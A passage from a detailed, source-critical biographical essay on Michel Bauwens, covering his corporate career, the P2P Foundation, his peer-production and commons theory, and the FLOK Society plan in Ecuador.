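# Michel Bauwens: from telecom strategist to founder of the P2P Foundation

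## Librarian, entrepreneur and telecom strategist, 1983 to 2002

Michel Bauwens (born 1958) is a Belgian writer and organiser who founded the Foundation for Peer-to-Peer Alternatives, usually called the P2P Foundation. The foundation is a network of researchers who study how people produce and govern things together without direction from managers or markets. He began this work after two decades at a government library, an oil company, a magazine, two internet start-ups and a national telephone company.

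Nearly everything he has written since uses the terms "commons" and "peer production". A commons is a resource that a community maintains and governs by its own rules. The traditional example is a village pasture, where the families who graze animals decide together how many each may bring. Peer production means making something useful through voluntary contributions to a shared pool, without prices or managers to coordinate the work. On Wikipedia, for example, writers choose their own subjects, and other writers later correct or delete the result. In *P2P*, a long interview from 2006, Poynder asked what was new about this, and Bauwens pointed to the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, who had called it a third mode of production beside the market and the state.

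Most of the dates in Bauwens's early career come from a single CV that he supplied to Lattes, the Brazilian database of researchers. The Brazilian aggregator site Escavador reproduces it as *Michel Bauwens*. There is independent evidence for only some of the posts.

### The librarian

Bauwens took a master's degree in international relations at the Free University of Brussels in 1981. In 1983 he joined the United States Information Agency, which presented American policy and culture to foreign publics, as an analyst and reference librarian. In *P2P and the Corporation*, Bauwens (2005) remembered this as a happy first job in which he distributed the US government's positions and gave readers access to the full range of the American opinion press. He liked the service ethic of the reference desk. He later described himself as "a librarian by training" to the journalist Noronha (2006), in *Virtually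 obsessed... with the peer-to-peer world*, although his degree suggests he trained on the job.

The biographies disagree about when he left the agency. Kosmos Journal's *Michel Bauwens* puts him there from 1983 to 2000, and the same wording appears in a biographical text on the Escavador page. But both texts also have him at British Petroleum from 1990 to 1993 and at Belgacom from 1999. The job list in his CV ends the agency post in 1990, and the agency gave him its Meritorious Honor Award in July of that year, so "2000" is almost certainly a slip for 1990. The P2P Foundation's *Michel Bauwens* describes a "nine year stint", while the CV allows only seven years, but both are too short for him to have stayed until 2000.

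At BP he became business information manager for BP Nutrition, the company's agribusiness division, in Antwerp. He supplied its top managers with business intelligence during a large cost-cutting exercise and much feuding between factions, from which he says his neutral position protected him. He also had the freedom to build what he called a virtual library, a company library that used electronic sources instead of shelves. The citation for an internal BP prize he won in 1993 describes it as "a total electronic information environment". Poynder called it the first virtual library, but Kosmos Journal's "one of the first" is the safer claim.

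The work brought him a second award, this one confirmed by the organization that gave it. SLA Europe, an association of information professionals, lists Bauwens as the first winner of its European Special Librarian of the Year award, under 1994. His CV dates the award to December 1993. Both dates are correct if the association announced the 1994 award at the end of the previous year.

Kosmos Journal reports that people credit Bauwens with coining the concept of the "cybrarian", a librarian who works in the electronic realm. Bauwens told Poynder that some did give him the credit but that he was not sure it was "strictly correct", because several people often coin the same term independently once a technology creates the need for it. The dictionary site Word Spy's *cybrarian* traces the word to March 1992, when Roderick Cave used it in the journal *New Zealand Libraries*. Cave wrote that "it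 has been suggested" that librarians, or cybrarians, should link people who have information with people who seek it, so the word may already have been in use. Bauwens was at BP by then and could have come up with it on his own, but this evidence does not show that he invented it. He certainly helped to spread it. The conference listing in dblp's *17. Essen Symposium 1994* has him speaking that October on "Cyberspace, Virtualization, and the Role of Cybrarians".

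### Wave, eCom and Kyberco

In 1994 Bauwens was editor-in-chief of *Wave*, a Flemish magazine about digital culture that Noronha likens to the American monthly *Wired*. A notice from the time, in Strangelove's essay *Cyberspace and the Changing Landscape of the Self*, confirms the post. The notice announced that the new magazine would run a translation of the essay, and listed Bauwens, editor in chief at Riverland Publications in Zaventem, outside Brussels, as the contact. The plan was to publish *Wave* in Dutch and French across the Benelux countries and France, but it closed the same year. According to Bauwens, it was ahead of its time.

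Bauwens left publishing with a low opinion of its business practices. He says one magazine, which he does not name, overprinted by 90 per cent and immediately destroyed the surplus, because a bigger official print run brought in more advertising revenue. He also complains of constant pressure to slant articles towards advertisers' interests.

His first start-up, eCom, dates from 1995 and built intranets and extranets, private websites that a company sets up for its own staff or for its suppliers and customers. Alcatel, the French telecommunications group, later bought it. This is the best-supported part of his business career. According to an IBM customer story, a Belgian firm called The E-Corporation was formed in August 1999 through a merger between Net It Be and Alcatel E-com, which the promotional text describes as the Belgian leader in building intranets. This fits Bauwens's CV, which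 gives "the eCorporation" as the later name of his company. The IBM story is evidence for the company and for Alcatel's ownership, but the claim that Bauwens founded it comes from Bauwens himself.

Kyberco followed in 1997, selling internet marketing and website promotion. Bauwens said in the Poynder interview that he sold Kyberco to a Belgian holding company called Virtuology, which later became Tagora. That would explain why the CV names the buyer as Virtuology and Kosmos Journal names it as Tagora. The P2P Foundation's page calls it "Virtuaholdings", presumably a garbled version of Virtuology. The only evidence for the sale is Bauwens's own account.

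By his own account he was better at starting companies than at running them. Once a firm reached 25 to 40 employees, he told Poynder, the management workload grew and he lost interest. He enjoyed the cooperative mood among the young staff and disliked the money around them. He wrote in 2005 that investors seeking quick gains destroyed many projects by hurrying them to market when they needed time to grow. This experience matters for his later theory that innovation can start without capital.

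During these years Bauwens also worked with the Belgian director Frank Theys on a three-hour television documentary, *TechnoCalyps: the Metaphysics of Technology and the End of Man*. It was about transhumanism, the idea that people can and perhaps should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. For the original version, Bauwens co-wrote the script, did the research and, as he told Poynder, conducted 40 interviews on biotechnology, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology. Belgian and Dutch television showed it in 1997 and 1998. Bauwens had no part in a new version, which Theys directed and which was due for release in 2006. From 1998 to 2000 Bauwens taught a postgraduate course in Brussels on what he called the anthropology of digital society.

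### Belgacom

Before his last corporate job, Bauwens worked briefly at an international internet consultancy. His CV lists him as marketing manager at USWeb/CKS from 1999 to 2000, while Kosmos Journal describes a European post in "thought leadership" at marchFIRST, apparently the same business under a later name. He liked his Belgian colleagues but was appalled by the wider firm. He wrote that if a small country office asked for help with a project, a larger office would take the project away.

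He then became e-business strategy director at Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecommunications company, which had about 25,000 employees. *Gordon Cook Interviews Michel Bauwens* (Cook, 2010) and Kosmos Journal both give his dates there as 1999 to 2002. His CV gives 2000 as the start of the strategy post, which leaves more time for the consultancy. The starting date remains uncertain because no company record or press report confirms it, and what is known of his time at Belgacom comes from Bauwens.

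He described three tasks to Cook, who publishes a newsletter for telecommunications executives. The first was to turn Belgacom into an "e" company, one that understood the internet. The second was to bring its various internet businesses under a coherent strategy. The third was to head an internal think tank on long-term strategy.

By Bauwens's account, the first task failed almost from the start. The executive who had backed him was gone by the time he arrived, and the e-business project served as cover for cost-cutting. He claims that a team of 60 produced less in three years than five people at a dotcom did in three months. He was told that small technical jobs would take more than 100 working days and need a 40-page document for approval, though his graduate students could finish them in a weekend. He complained to top management without success, then asked for a transfer. He proposed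 the think tank himself, but had lost most of his enthusiasm by the time the company accepted it.

This account gives only Bauwens's side, and he wrote it to explain why he quit. He partly concedes this, saying he may simply have had bad luck. The 2005 article does not name the company, but the job title leaves little doubt about which one it was.

### Why he left

Bauwens gave several different kinds of reasons, one of which was accounting. He wrote that after his transfer, his new group mainly produced "largely fake numbers" for political reasons, and that planners favoured large, expensive investments because these brought control over resources. He told Cook that the accounts of large companies were about as trustworthy as the statistics in Soviet five-year plans. He offers no document or second witness for these serious charges.

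Bauwens also thought that Belgacom could not change. He called it "a phone company by culture" that wanted to become something else but never worked out how, and said its divisions fought one another constantly. He concluded that companies in general would reform only under outside pressure, so anyone who wanted change had to work in civil society. One telephone company, recently a state monopoly, is thin evidence for a claim about all companies. His second argument is stronger because it does not depend on Belgacom. He argued that companies must buy as cheaply and sell as dearly as competition allows, so they have no reason of their own to count the costs they push onto others.

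He also followed the figures for land, water, climate and energy. He thought they were all getting worse and nobody was responding seriously. He left in 2002 and moved to Thailand in March 2003.

### Innovation before capital

What turned this disenchantment into a theory was the dotcom crash. Bauwens's fullest statement of the reasoning is the one he gave to Cook in 2010, and it goes like this:

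1. On the standard view, which he associates with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, investors risk capital on innovators and then use intellectual property to lock in the gains. Money comes first.
2. In April 2001 the internet bubble burst, and start-ups could no longer raise capital. People said that the innovation machine was stuck.
3. Innovation on the internet sped up.
4. Therefore innovation no longer needs capital at the outset. In knowledge, software and design it needs capable people with computers and access to a network.
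5. Capital becomes necessary only at the end, when so many users arrive that they overwhelm the servers.

The argument depends most on its third step, which is also its weakest. Bauwens supports it with the remark that the internet writer Clay Shirky noticed the same thing. He cites no count of new projects, products or users before and after the crash, and his examples add little support. He names Facebook, BitTorrent, eBay and Google as things that a few people could create by writing code, but eBay and Google both began in the 1990s, when investors were putting large sums into the internet. The examples show that a small team could start with little money, but not what happened after the investors' money had gone.

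Russ Volckmann, the editor who published Bauwens's 2005 article, wrote in his introduction that peer-to-peer projects seem to depend on technology that corporations produce, so the cost of that infrastructure should be included in the calculation. A programmer in 2002 needed no investor because others had already invested in the cables, the computers and the software industry's training. On this reading, capital still had to come first, but it no longer came from the individual project's budget.

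Bauwens makes two concessions. Some innovation needs "a really big machine", and there investment must still come first. This confines his thesis to things made of information and leaves out a new drug or a chip factory. Success also costs money even in software, since a service with millions of users needs far more equipment than one with a hundred. These concessions leave the narrower claim that a digital project can often prove itself before anyone invests in it. That is much weaker than innovation without capital, the phrase he also uses, and weaker still than his further claim that no corporate group can hope to compete with a whole network.

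But Bauwens did not want to leave scaling to investors. He told Cook that growth needs capital if the aim is to monetise and monopolise the result. He cited the free-software lawyer Eben Moglen's argument that nothing about Facebook requires a central system, and said the company centralises to capture its users' data. His alternative, which he calls internetworking, is for many small groups to connect to one another without a single owner having to house them all. He admits that whoever scales this way gives up control over anything scarce enough to sell, which "causes all kinds of problems".

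One of those problems is wages. Bauwens says that many people now find meaningful work regardless of pay, on weekends and between jobs, and that a recession only gives them more time for it. He adds that they sometimes have to leave such work in order to survive. Start-up capital pays for machines and also for people's rent while they build something that earns nothing yet. Without it, an employer, a family or the state has to support them during those months.

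## The P2P Foundation, its theory and the co-authored books

### From sabbatical to foundation

Bauwens wrote an essay on peer-to-peer relations before he left Belgacom. He told Cook that he wrote it in about 2001, after noticing the same pattern in many unrelated fields, and then decided to take two years off to study that pattern. The sabbatical began in October 2002, according to the magazine interview *Michael Bauwens* (Bauwens and Gordon-Farleigh, 2020).

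His accounts of those two years differ. In 2006 he told Poynder that he had spent one year reading and one year writing. In 2010 he told Cook that he had travelled for six months, studied Thai culture for six months and read for a year, without mentioning any writing. He was writing by the winter of 2004–05, because a draft of his long essay *P2P and Human Evolution* (2005) is dated 1 March 2005 and followed several months of collaboration with Remi Sussan.

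Bauwens believed that corporate life had left him unable to think beyond the short term, so he read about Rome, Byzantium and the end of feudalism, looking for "phase transitions", periods in which one economic system replaces another. He concluded that a new system grows inside the old one, and that the old rulers help it grow because they find it useful. In his view, feudal lords in crisis used capitalism to survive for another 250 years, and in doing so helped it replace them. He expected large companies to do the same with peer production. Two past transitions are a small sample and cannot show that a third has begun. But the analogy explains why Bauwens is so relaxed, for a critic of capitalism, when companies adopt the things he admires.

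The P2P Foundation dates from 2005 or 2006, depending on what counts as founding it. In 2005 it was little more than a name, some essays and a mailing list. The March draft already uses the name. In *Role of Michel Bauwens and the P2P Foundation*, Dafermos describes the early foundation as basically a list that Bauwens started that year to share his reflections. The foundation's *About* page also gives 2005. But Bauwens told Ede, in *A Changemaker Profile of Michel Bauwens* (2013), that he founded it in 2006, and the geography journal Antipode gives the same year. In 2006, as he told Poynder at the time, he first put his main effort into the foundation's online presence.

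The legal entity came last, established by a notary in Amsterdam on 16 January 2007 with James Burke as chairman and Bauwens as secretary, according to the P2P Foundation's *Incorporating Documents* (2007). Bauwens (2009), in *History of the P2P Foundation*, wrote that it had "no real existence so far", and Burke added that nobody had ever used it to apply for funding. So 2005 is the best date for the network and 2007 for the legal entity.

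In 2006 the foundation consisted of a newsletter, a blog and a wiki. Bauwens went from receiving five emails a week to 25 a day. He told Poynder that ten to twelve people contributed on most days and another two dozen once or twice a week. Burke developed the blog, and Brice Leblevennec, a Belgian entrepreneur, supplied server space and technical help. Money came from newsletter subscribers' donations and a small grant from a network of consultants.

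Three years later Bauwens described a much less even division of labour. In May 2009 he told the foundation's mailing list that he produced 90 per cent of the blog, at three or four items a day, and about 85 per cent of the wiki, at 5 to 25 items a day. He had spent eight hours a day on this until he took a job, and about four since. The work was largely unpaid. Both accounts can be true, because people also contributed by running servers, organising meetings and arguing on the list. By November 2020 the wiki had 46,070 pages, by the foundation's own count.

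### Peer to peer as a relation between people

In 2005 most people who knew the term "peer-to-peer" knew it from file-sharing services such as Kazaa, where users' computers exchanged music directly. That year Bauwens gave it a much wider meaning in his essay *The Political Economy of Peer Production*, which remains the most compact statement of his theory. For him, P2P is a relation between people, which computers make possible on a large scale.

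Bauwens defined P2P for Poynder as the "relational dynamic at work in distributed networks", meaning any situation in which people can connect freely and without coercion. The essay uses a stricter definition that counts only processes that aim at the widest possible participation. A second-hand sale between two strangers online would meet the first definition but not the second. The rest of the theory is about shared work, so it depends on the stricter definition.

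A distributed network, in Bauwens's sense, may have hubs, but nobody has to use them. His example is the highway system, where a driver can go around any junction. In a decentralised network, traffic has to pass through one of several hubs, as passengers do in the American airport system. The distinction is about power, because whoever controls an obligatory hub can set terms for everyone who passes through it. It is harder to apply when a hub is formally optional but everybody's friends use it.

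Equipotentiality is the assumption that people can choose their own contributions, which their peers judge afterwards. Wikipedia works this way, publishing first and selecting later, whereas an academic journal checks credentials and selects before it publishes. Bauwens recognises that abilities differ, and quotes the psychologist Jorge Ferrer, for whom people are superior and inferior to one another in different skills, with no skill ranking above the rest. He also accepts that judging afterwards works best where mistakes do little harm. He told Cook that nobody dies of an error in a Wikipedia article, whereas software for a nuclear plant has to work, so a project's purpose determines how strict its discipline must be.

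The essay adds "holoptism", which means every participant can see the project's aims and everyone else's contributions. In a hierarchy, by contrast, people learn what their superiors think they need to know.

Bauwens lists five preconditions for peer production: cheap computers and an open internet, a web on which anyone can publish, tools such as wikis for working together, licences that protect the result, and a culture of educated people willing to cooperate. He calls the computers "distributed fixed capital", a more careful position than his slogan about innovation without capital. *The Grammar of Peer Production*, a later restatement of the theory by Kostakis and Bauwens, keeps the cultural requirement but lists it fourth.

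To compare P2P with older arrangements, Bauwens borrowed a scheme from the anthropologist Alan Page Fiske, who argued that people everywhere organise social life with four models:

- **Communal sharing:** members of a group use something in common and keep no accounts.
- **Authority ranking:** subordinates defer to superiors, who owe them protection.
- **Equality matching:** people keep track of favours and return them.
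- **Market pricing:** people exchange things at a rate, such as a price or a wage.

Bauwens classes peer production as communal sharing, one of Fiske's four models. So he rejects the popular label "gift economy", because a gift creates an obligation to give something back and reading Wikipedia doesn't. He also argues that one model dominates in each era: reciprocal gifts in tribal societies, authority under feudalism and market pricing under capitalism. This makes an era of communal sharing look like the natural next step. He says only that the sequence "can plausibly be argued", and the four models would be just as useful if history had no such order.

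### Linux as an example

In part one of *The Political Economy of Peer Production*, Bauwens divides P2P into three processes. In peer production, people make things for a community to use instead of goods to sell. In peer governance, the producers run the project themselves. Peer property makes the result available to everyone, under rules that stop anyone from claiming it as private property. Linux, the free operating system, involves all three.

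Production begins with the existing source code, which anyone can copy. A programmer whose printer does not work with Linux writes the missing code and submits it. No manager assigns the job, and no price signals that it is worth doing.

Somebody then has to decide whether new code is good enough. Bauwens told Cook that "peer governance is not democracy". Contributors choose their own tasks, so they don't need to vote on who does what, but good code is scarce and needs a gatekeeper. In Linux the gatekeepers are maintainers, with Torvalds at the top, and programmers call this arrangement a benevolent dictatorship. Anyone who disagrees can "fork" the project, which means copying all the code and developing it independently. For Bauwens this right distinguishes the hierarchy from a company's, where an employee with a good idea may be turned down. A fork needs its own contributors, so the threat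 is strongest when many people are unhappy at once.

The property rules come from the General Public License. Anyone may use, change or sell the program, but whoever distributes a changed version must release its source code on the same terms. Bauwens writes that such code goes into the "public domain", which is legally wrong. The licence works because the programmers keep their copyright and can enforce the condition.

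Linux is a purer example of peer property than of peer production, since many of its programmers now write it as employees of technology companies. In his own essay, Bauwens counts company-sponsored software as only partly P2P and excludes work that answers to a corporate hierarchy. According to an essay for ZCommunications' Reimagining Society Project, most peer-production projects depend on a small core group, whose members may be on a payroll.

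### What Bauwens added to Benkler

Benkler coined the term "commons-based peer production" and argued that free software was one example of something much broader. He described it as a third mode of production alongside markets and firms. Bauwens, in his retelling, replaces firms with the state. This small change reflects their different interests, since Benkler wanted to know why people sometimes organise work without prices or bosses, while Bauwens was comparing whole economic systems.

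Benkler also uses the word "commons" more carefully. In chapter 3 of *The Wealth of Networks* (2006), "commons-based" means that nobody has an exclusive right to the inputs and outputs, and he points out that not all commons-based work is peer production. A scientist who works alone and gives the results away, for example, does commons-based work but not peer production.

Bauwens told Poynder that Benkler and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig "operate within the horizon of the present market economy", while he chose to look beyond it. His main addition was to predict that the market would become a subsystem of an economy with unpaid peer production at its core. Around that core he imagined local exchange of services, a market in scarce goods that no longer depended on endless growth, and a state acting as neutral arbiter.

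Dafermos, who had worked on Bauwens's research team in Ecuador, traces Bauwens's prediction to Oekonux, an earlier project whose members saw free software as the germ of a society after capitalism. Oekonux fell into obscurity, but Bauwens made its thesis widely known. In *Is Peer Production a Real Mode of Production?*, Bauwens later asked whether his own "third mode" label was correct. In the classical sense, a mode of production includes how people obtain what they need to live, and he now described peer production as a "seed form" within capitalism.

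### Platforms and the missing income

The most original part of the 2005 essay describes a new kind of capitalist that Bauwens saw emerging, which he called netarchical, from "hierarchy of the network". Older information companies depend on patents and copyrights. Netarchical firms hold some intellectual property too, but their power comes from owning the platforms on which other people cooperate. Amazon built its business around customers' reviews, eBay around customers' auctions and Google around pages that other people wrote.

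Bauwens told Poynder in 2006 that the new social websites were "a welcome development", though he advised communities to build their own alternatives as a backup. By 2014 he was more critical. In Poynder's second interview, *Working for a phase transition to an open commons-based knowledge society*, he spoke of "direct exploitation", because users create the value of Facebook and the owners take all the money. He argued that this could not last, because people who earn nothing for the value they create cannot buy goods. But most Facebook users earn their wages elsewhere, and posting photographs does not reduce those wages. The argument holds only where unpaid or badly paid platform work replaces a job.

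The essay acknowledges that peer production, too, "offers no solution to the material survival of its participants", who depend on wages from the market. Bauwens proposed a universal basic income but told Poynder it was "surely several decades away". When Poynder asked how anyone would pay the bills in the meantime, Bauwens first called it a funny question, then said that he had no fixed answer and that there would be many business models. He told Ede that constant financial insecurity had been the hardest part of his own work.

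*Peer Production and Social Change*, a handbook chapter, makes the criticism more general, arguing that commoners regularly fail to deal with the questions that unpaid labour raises. Bauwens raised these questions from the start, but he had no remedy that peer producers could adopt without first winning over a government.

### The charge of utopianism

Poynder suggested in 2006 that critics might call all this unrealistically utopian. Bauwens replied that he was describing existing trends and trying to strengthen them, which he called a "concrete utopia". He conceded that one part, the hope that people would treat each other as peers everywhere, was utopian in the ordinary sense. He gave Ede much the same answer in 2013.

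The critics doubted that projects like Linux and Wikipedia could become the core of an economy. The reply is partly convincing, because few people in the 1980s would have predicted either project, but more examples from software do not settle whether the critics are right.

By 2014 Poynder thought events might have favoured the sceptics. Markets had gained more control after the 2008 financial crisis. Much online cooperation now took place on platforms such as Facebook, whose owners kept the proceeds, and phone apps were drawing people from the open web into partly closed systems. Bauwens agreed that economic forces controlled most P2P activity. But he pointed to open hardware, shared workshops, 3D printing and the new Pirate Parties, and said, without giving figures, that social P2P initiatives were growing exponentially everywhere he went. He also said his thinking had become "more directly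 political".

### The co-authored books

*Peer Production Theory Moves into the Mainstream* (Dafermos, 2020) reports that Bauwens founded the Commons Strategies Group in 2009 with David Bollier, an American commons theorist, and Silke Helfrich, a German author and activist. The group held large conferences in Berlin in 2010 and 2013 and published two anthologies. Bauwens told Gordon-Farleigh that he started working with the group in 2011, but he also credited the group with the 2010 conference, so 2009 is more likely.

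His first widely distributed book was a long interview with the Belgian writer Jean Lievens, published in Dutch in 2013 as *De wereld redden* ("Saving the World") and in French in 2015 as *Sauver le monde*. The subtitle presents peer-to-peer as a route to a post-capitalist society. The book builds on an argument Bauwens had been making since 2006, that economies treat nature as if it were infinite, although it is running out, and use patents and copyright to make knowledge scarce, although copying it costs almost nothing. He wants to limit the use of nature and let knowledge circulate freely.

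*Network Society and Future Scenarios for a Collaborative Economy* (2014) is more systematic. Bauwens wrote it with Vasilis Kostakis of Tallinn University of Technology, his main co-author since the early 2010s. Kostakis had founded the P2P Lab in 2012 as the foundation's research branch. Bauwens and Kostakis sort possible futures into four scenarios, based on whether the economy serves private profit or a commons and whether control is centralised and global or distributed and local.

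| Scenario | Purpose | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Netarchical capitalism | Profit | People cooperate on global platforms that companies own |
| Distributed capitalism | Profit | Many individuals run the network and use it to make money |
| Resilient communities | Commons | Local groups produce more for themselves and prepare for scarcity |
| Global commons | Commons | Local producers draw on a worldwide pool of knowledge and designs |

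Kostakis and Bauwens favour the global commons. Bauwens had already told Cook that local production was not enough, because a small workshop cannot compete with a multinational unless it can use what similar workshops elsewhere have learned. The scenarios also correct the 2005 essay, which had placed great hope in distributed networks. By 2014 Bauwens accepted that a network could be fully distributed and still serve private profit.

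Their example of distributed capitalism was Bitcoin. On 11 February 2009 its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, announced the currency on the foundation's research mailing list, in *Bitcoin open source implementation of P2P currency*. Nakamoto also posted the announcement on the foundation's forum. According to Blockworks' *Living history* (2025), Bauwens recalled an email from Nakamoto "explaining why he was publishing his white paper on our site". The paper had already appeared elsewhere, and the February message only linked to it. Nakamoto had presented it on a cryptography mailing list in October 2008, in *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, and announced the software on the same list in January 2009, in *Bitcoin v0.1 released*.

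Bauwens was not critical at first either. In the mailing-list thread he thanked Nakamoto, asked for help with the wiki's page on Japanese projects and asked how soon people could use the currency in real life. In 2025 he said that Bitcoin's energy use had bothered him early on, but that he had been excited by a global currency that no company or state had created. He also complained that 12 people owned 70 per cent of all bitcoin. Blockworks thinks he misread figures for the wallets in which exchanges hold customers' coins.

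In *Peer to Peer: The Commons Manifesto* (2019), Bauwens, Kostakis and Pazaitis return to strategy. They present P2P as a social relation, a technology that lets the relation spread, and a way of producing that could replace capitalism. They divide businesses into "extractive" ones, which use up communities and nature, and "generative" ones, which give something back. A healthy project would have a community of contributors, a group of generative businesses that pay some of them, and a non-profit that looks after the shared infrastructure, as the Wikimedia Foundation does for Wikipedia. This model gives some contributors a way to earn a living, but it works only for projects that produce something a business can sell.

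Dafermos explains the politics behind it. Peer producers do not have to fight all capitalists at once, because some companies have an interest in keeping the commons healthy. They should ally with those companies and compete with the extractive platforms by setting up member-owned cooperatives. He calls this analysis "political par excellence" because it distinguishes friends from enemies. *Commons-Based Peer Production in the Work of Yochai Benkler*, a scholarly article that also covers Bauwens and Kostakis, finds a significant lack of the political dimension in their work. The two judgements are compatible, because a theory can identify allies without explaining how they would get a basic income through a parliament.

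## Commons plans for governments: Ecuador in 2014 and Ghent in 2017

In 2013 three public institutions in Ecuador asked Bauwens to lead the research for a plan to base the national economy on free and shared knowledge. He told Poynder that the institutions were the Coordinating Ministry of Knowledge and Human Talent, the national secretariat for higher education, science, technology and innovation (SENESCYT), and the Institute of Advanced National Studies, a state postgraduate university. The project's English name was FLOK Society, for "free, libre, open knowledge", and its Spanish name was Buen Conocer, "good knowledge".

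Bauwens did not start the project. *Buen Conocer / FLOK Society como proceso de investigación colaborativa y diseño participativo* (Barandiaran, Vila-Viñas and Vázquez, 2015) traces it to a meeting of activists, artists and programmers in Quito in June 2012. The institute, under its rector, Carlos Prieto, adopted the project in May 2013. Xabier Barandiaran and Daniel Vázquez wrote the founding document, which set the timetable, staffing and research areas. Vázquez directed the project.

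Ecuador had already adopted "good living" (*buen vivir*) in its 2008 constitution, and the national plan for 2013 to 2017 was named after it. The idea, which comes from the values of the indigenous peoples of the Andes, is that an economy should be judged by more than its material output. One goal of the plan was to move from an economy based on finite natural resources to one based on knowledge, an "infinite" resource. Ecuador exported oil and shrimp and imported most things of higher value. President Rafael Correa said in a broadcast that rich countries had once sold textiles to the suppliers of their wool and now sold them medicines and software (quoted in Guevara Barreto, *Lobby e industrias creativas*, 2023).

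FLOK itself added "good knowledge", which Vila Viñas describes in *FLOK Society en Ecuador 1.0* as the habitat of good living. Bauwens argued for it by saying that a dependent country cannot become fairer without knowledge it is free to use and share.

As research director until the end of June 2014, Bauwens wrote the general framework. Five coordinators under him covered education and science, material production, institutions, technical infrastructure and local communities. According to Dafermos's *FLOK Society project*, the project produced sixteen policy papers in less than a year.

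### The Commons Transition Plan

Bauwens called his framework the Commons Transition Plan. Such plans propose policies for moving an economy or a city towards production based on commons, and he believed his was the first for a whole country. The plan starts from his complaint about netarchical capitalism, in which platform owners keep the money. He asked Poynder to imagine "the Linux economy writ large", with the companies in the hands of the people who do the work.

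In this model the state plays the role that foundations play in free software, where they organise conferences and protect licences but leave the programming to others. Bauwens calls it a partner state, whose main economic task is to enable citizens to create and maintain commons. In a summary he posted to a mailing list in June 2015, he gave two ways for a government to do this. It can let the users of a public service help run it, while still guaranteeing equal access. Cooperatives in northern Italy and Quebec already provide social care in a similar way. It can also form "public-commons partnerships" with citizens, to replace public-private partnerships in which, he argues, the public often bears the losses and companies keep the gains.

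The comparison with a software foundation leaves out the state's power. A programmer who dislikes how a foundation behaves can fork the code, but citizens have no equivalent option and must pay taxes even to a state they oppose. Those who depend on a partner state for money and buildings would need some other protection against it.

Bauwens proposed open cooperatives as an alternative to ordinary companies. These produce commons as well as earning a living for their members. He thinks existing cooperatives come to resemble companies because they compete in the same markets and serve only their own members. An open cooperative's statutes would commit it to the common good. Its different stakeholders would share control, and it would have to add to a commons and organise across borders. Some social-care cooperatives already have such statutes and shared control. His example of adding to a commons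 was Alianza Solidaria, a housing cooperative in south Quito whose members each give 100 hours of work to clean the ravines around the estate and turn them into public parks. He wanted cooperatives to organise across borders because companies do, and a purely local movement would not have comparable power.

### The reciprocity licence

The plan's most contested proposal was a reciprocity licence, which would let contributors and non-commercial users use a commons freely but charge companies that use it without contributing. Copyleft licences, such as the one that covers Linux, let any company use a commons without paying, and Bauwens objected that multinationals end up dominating the economy around it. The reciprocity licence was still hypothetical. He modelled it on Dmytri Kleiner's stricter Peer Production License, which allows commercial use only by worker-owned businesses.

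FLOK had an open-machinery project in Sigchos, one of Ecuador's poorest districts. Suppose that farmers there publish the design of a threshing machine under a reciprocity licence:

- A public agricultural college, whose statutes bind it to the common good, builds the machine for its students and pays nothing.
- A family builds one to thresh its own grain and also pays nothing, because its use is non-commercial.
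- A workshop sells the machine for profit but publishes its improvements to the design. It has contributed, so it pays nothing either.
- A manufacturer sells the machine and gives nothing back. It must pay a moderate fee.

Under copyleft, the manufacturer would also pay nothing, but it would have to share any changed version of the design it distributed. Bauwens said the fee mattered less to him than bringing reciprocity into the market. But he does not specify in his summary how much a company must contribute to avoid the fee, so one trivial correction might be enough.

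In the journal *tripleC*, Bauwens and Kostakis (2014) argued for open cooperatives in *From the Communism of Capital to Capital for the Commons*. Meretz (2014) replied in the same journal with *Socialist Licenses?*, and Jakob Rigi then responded to all three writers.

FLOK's own organisers rejected such licences for practical reasons. Barandiaran and colleagues asked whether a public school would have to pay royalties on its pupils' books, and whether a small Ecuadorian firm should compensate a Dutch university laboratory. Under Bauwens's rules, the school would pay nothing because it is a public-interest institution, but the small firm would have to pay unless it had something to contribute. The organisers argued that poorer countries gain most when knowledge is free for everyone. They also wanted their texts to be compatible with Wikipedia, which accepts copyleft but not a ban on some commercial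 uses. FLOK therefore published its papers under copyleft licences, as its sponsors' agreement required.

The licence would also do little for the use Bauwens had most in mind. He told Poynder that Western scientists had long studied traditional communities' knowledge of plants and patented the results, and he offered the licence as a remedy. But copyright covers the wording of a text, not the facts in it. A drug company that reads which plant relieves a fever can test the plant without copying a sentence, so a copyright licence would give it no reason to pay.

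### From unpaid wages to the summit

Bauwens writes in *An Assessment of the FLOK Process* that soon after the research team arrived, its staff went three to five months without pay, until the end of March 2014, because of factional fighting in and around the institute. Opponents had the project's funding cut, and at one point the team was ready to leave. The fighting ended when Prieto, the rector who had backed FLOK, left. The project then got its funding back, along with money for a summit.

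On 1 April the team published about fifteen proposals on a website where readers could comment on single phrases or paragraphs. By the start of the summit, 140 people had left 949 comments. At the summit, held in Quito from 27 to 30 May, officials, activists and experts divided into fourteen working groups. Most groups were to spend one day on a paper's theory, one on its policies and one on its practical projects. Some papers were corrected, and others were given to new authors. The papers on connectivity and free software absorbed the one on cybersecurity. Bauwens left at the end of June, when the research team's contracts ended.

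According to the organisers, a local organisation, Infodesarrollo, held 25 workshops across all 24 provinces for more than 1,000 people, and 196 people from over 100 organisations attended the summit. Vila Viñas's evaluation puts the total at more than 1,500 active participants. The 2015 book, which he co-edited, counts about 500 people who took a direct and active part, and reaches 1,500 only by including those who attended the provincial workshops.

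According to Barandiaran and colleagues, people at those workshops cared about health, access to medicines, education and income from their work. They were less interested in proposals to bring free knowledge into production, especially through digital technology. This suggests that many of the 1,500 participants discussed the knowledge economy without necessarily supporting FLOK's version of it.

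### Two accounts of FLOK

Bauwens and the organisers disagree most about how the project was run. He describes a strict hierarchy that kept his researchers out of planning the summit, and personal, secretive control of the budget. He alleges that people who disagreed with the management had to leave and then faced smears, including accusations of spying. He also says someone tried to discourage him from writing an independent evaluation by threatening to publish private emails, and that there was a threat of physical intimidation at the summit. The organisers' book presents FLOK as a working model of the society it proposed, with its finances, agreements and research open to public inspection.

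Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since the organisers were describing their own management and Bauwens was explaining why his foundation would never use the FLOK name again. His complaint about administration has some outside support. Cook, who had interviewed him in 2010, also became critical of FLOK, and Bauwens told Poynder that this followed misunderstandings over promised funding for Cook's participation. The episode is evidence of disorder but not of threats. *Questioning technology in South America* (2017), an independent ethnographic study, draws on interviews with FLOK's coordinators, but its subject is the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's theory of democratic control over technology.

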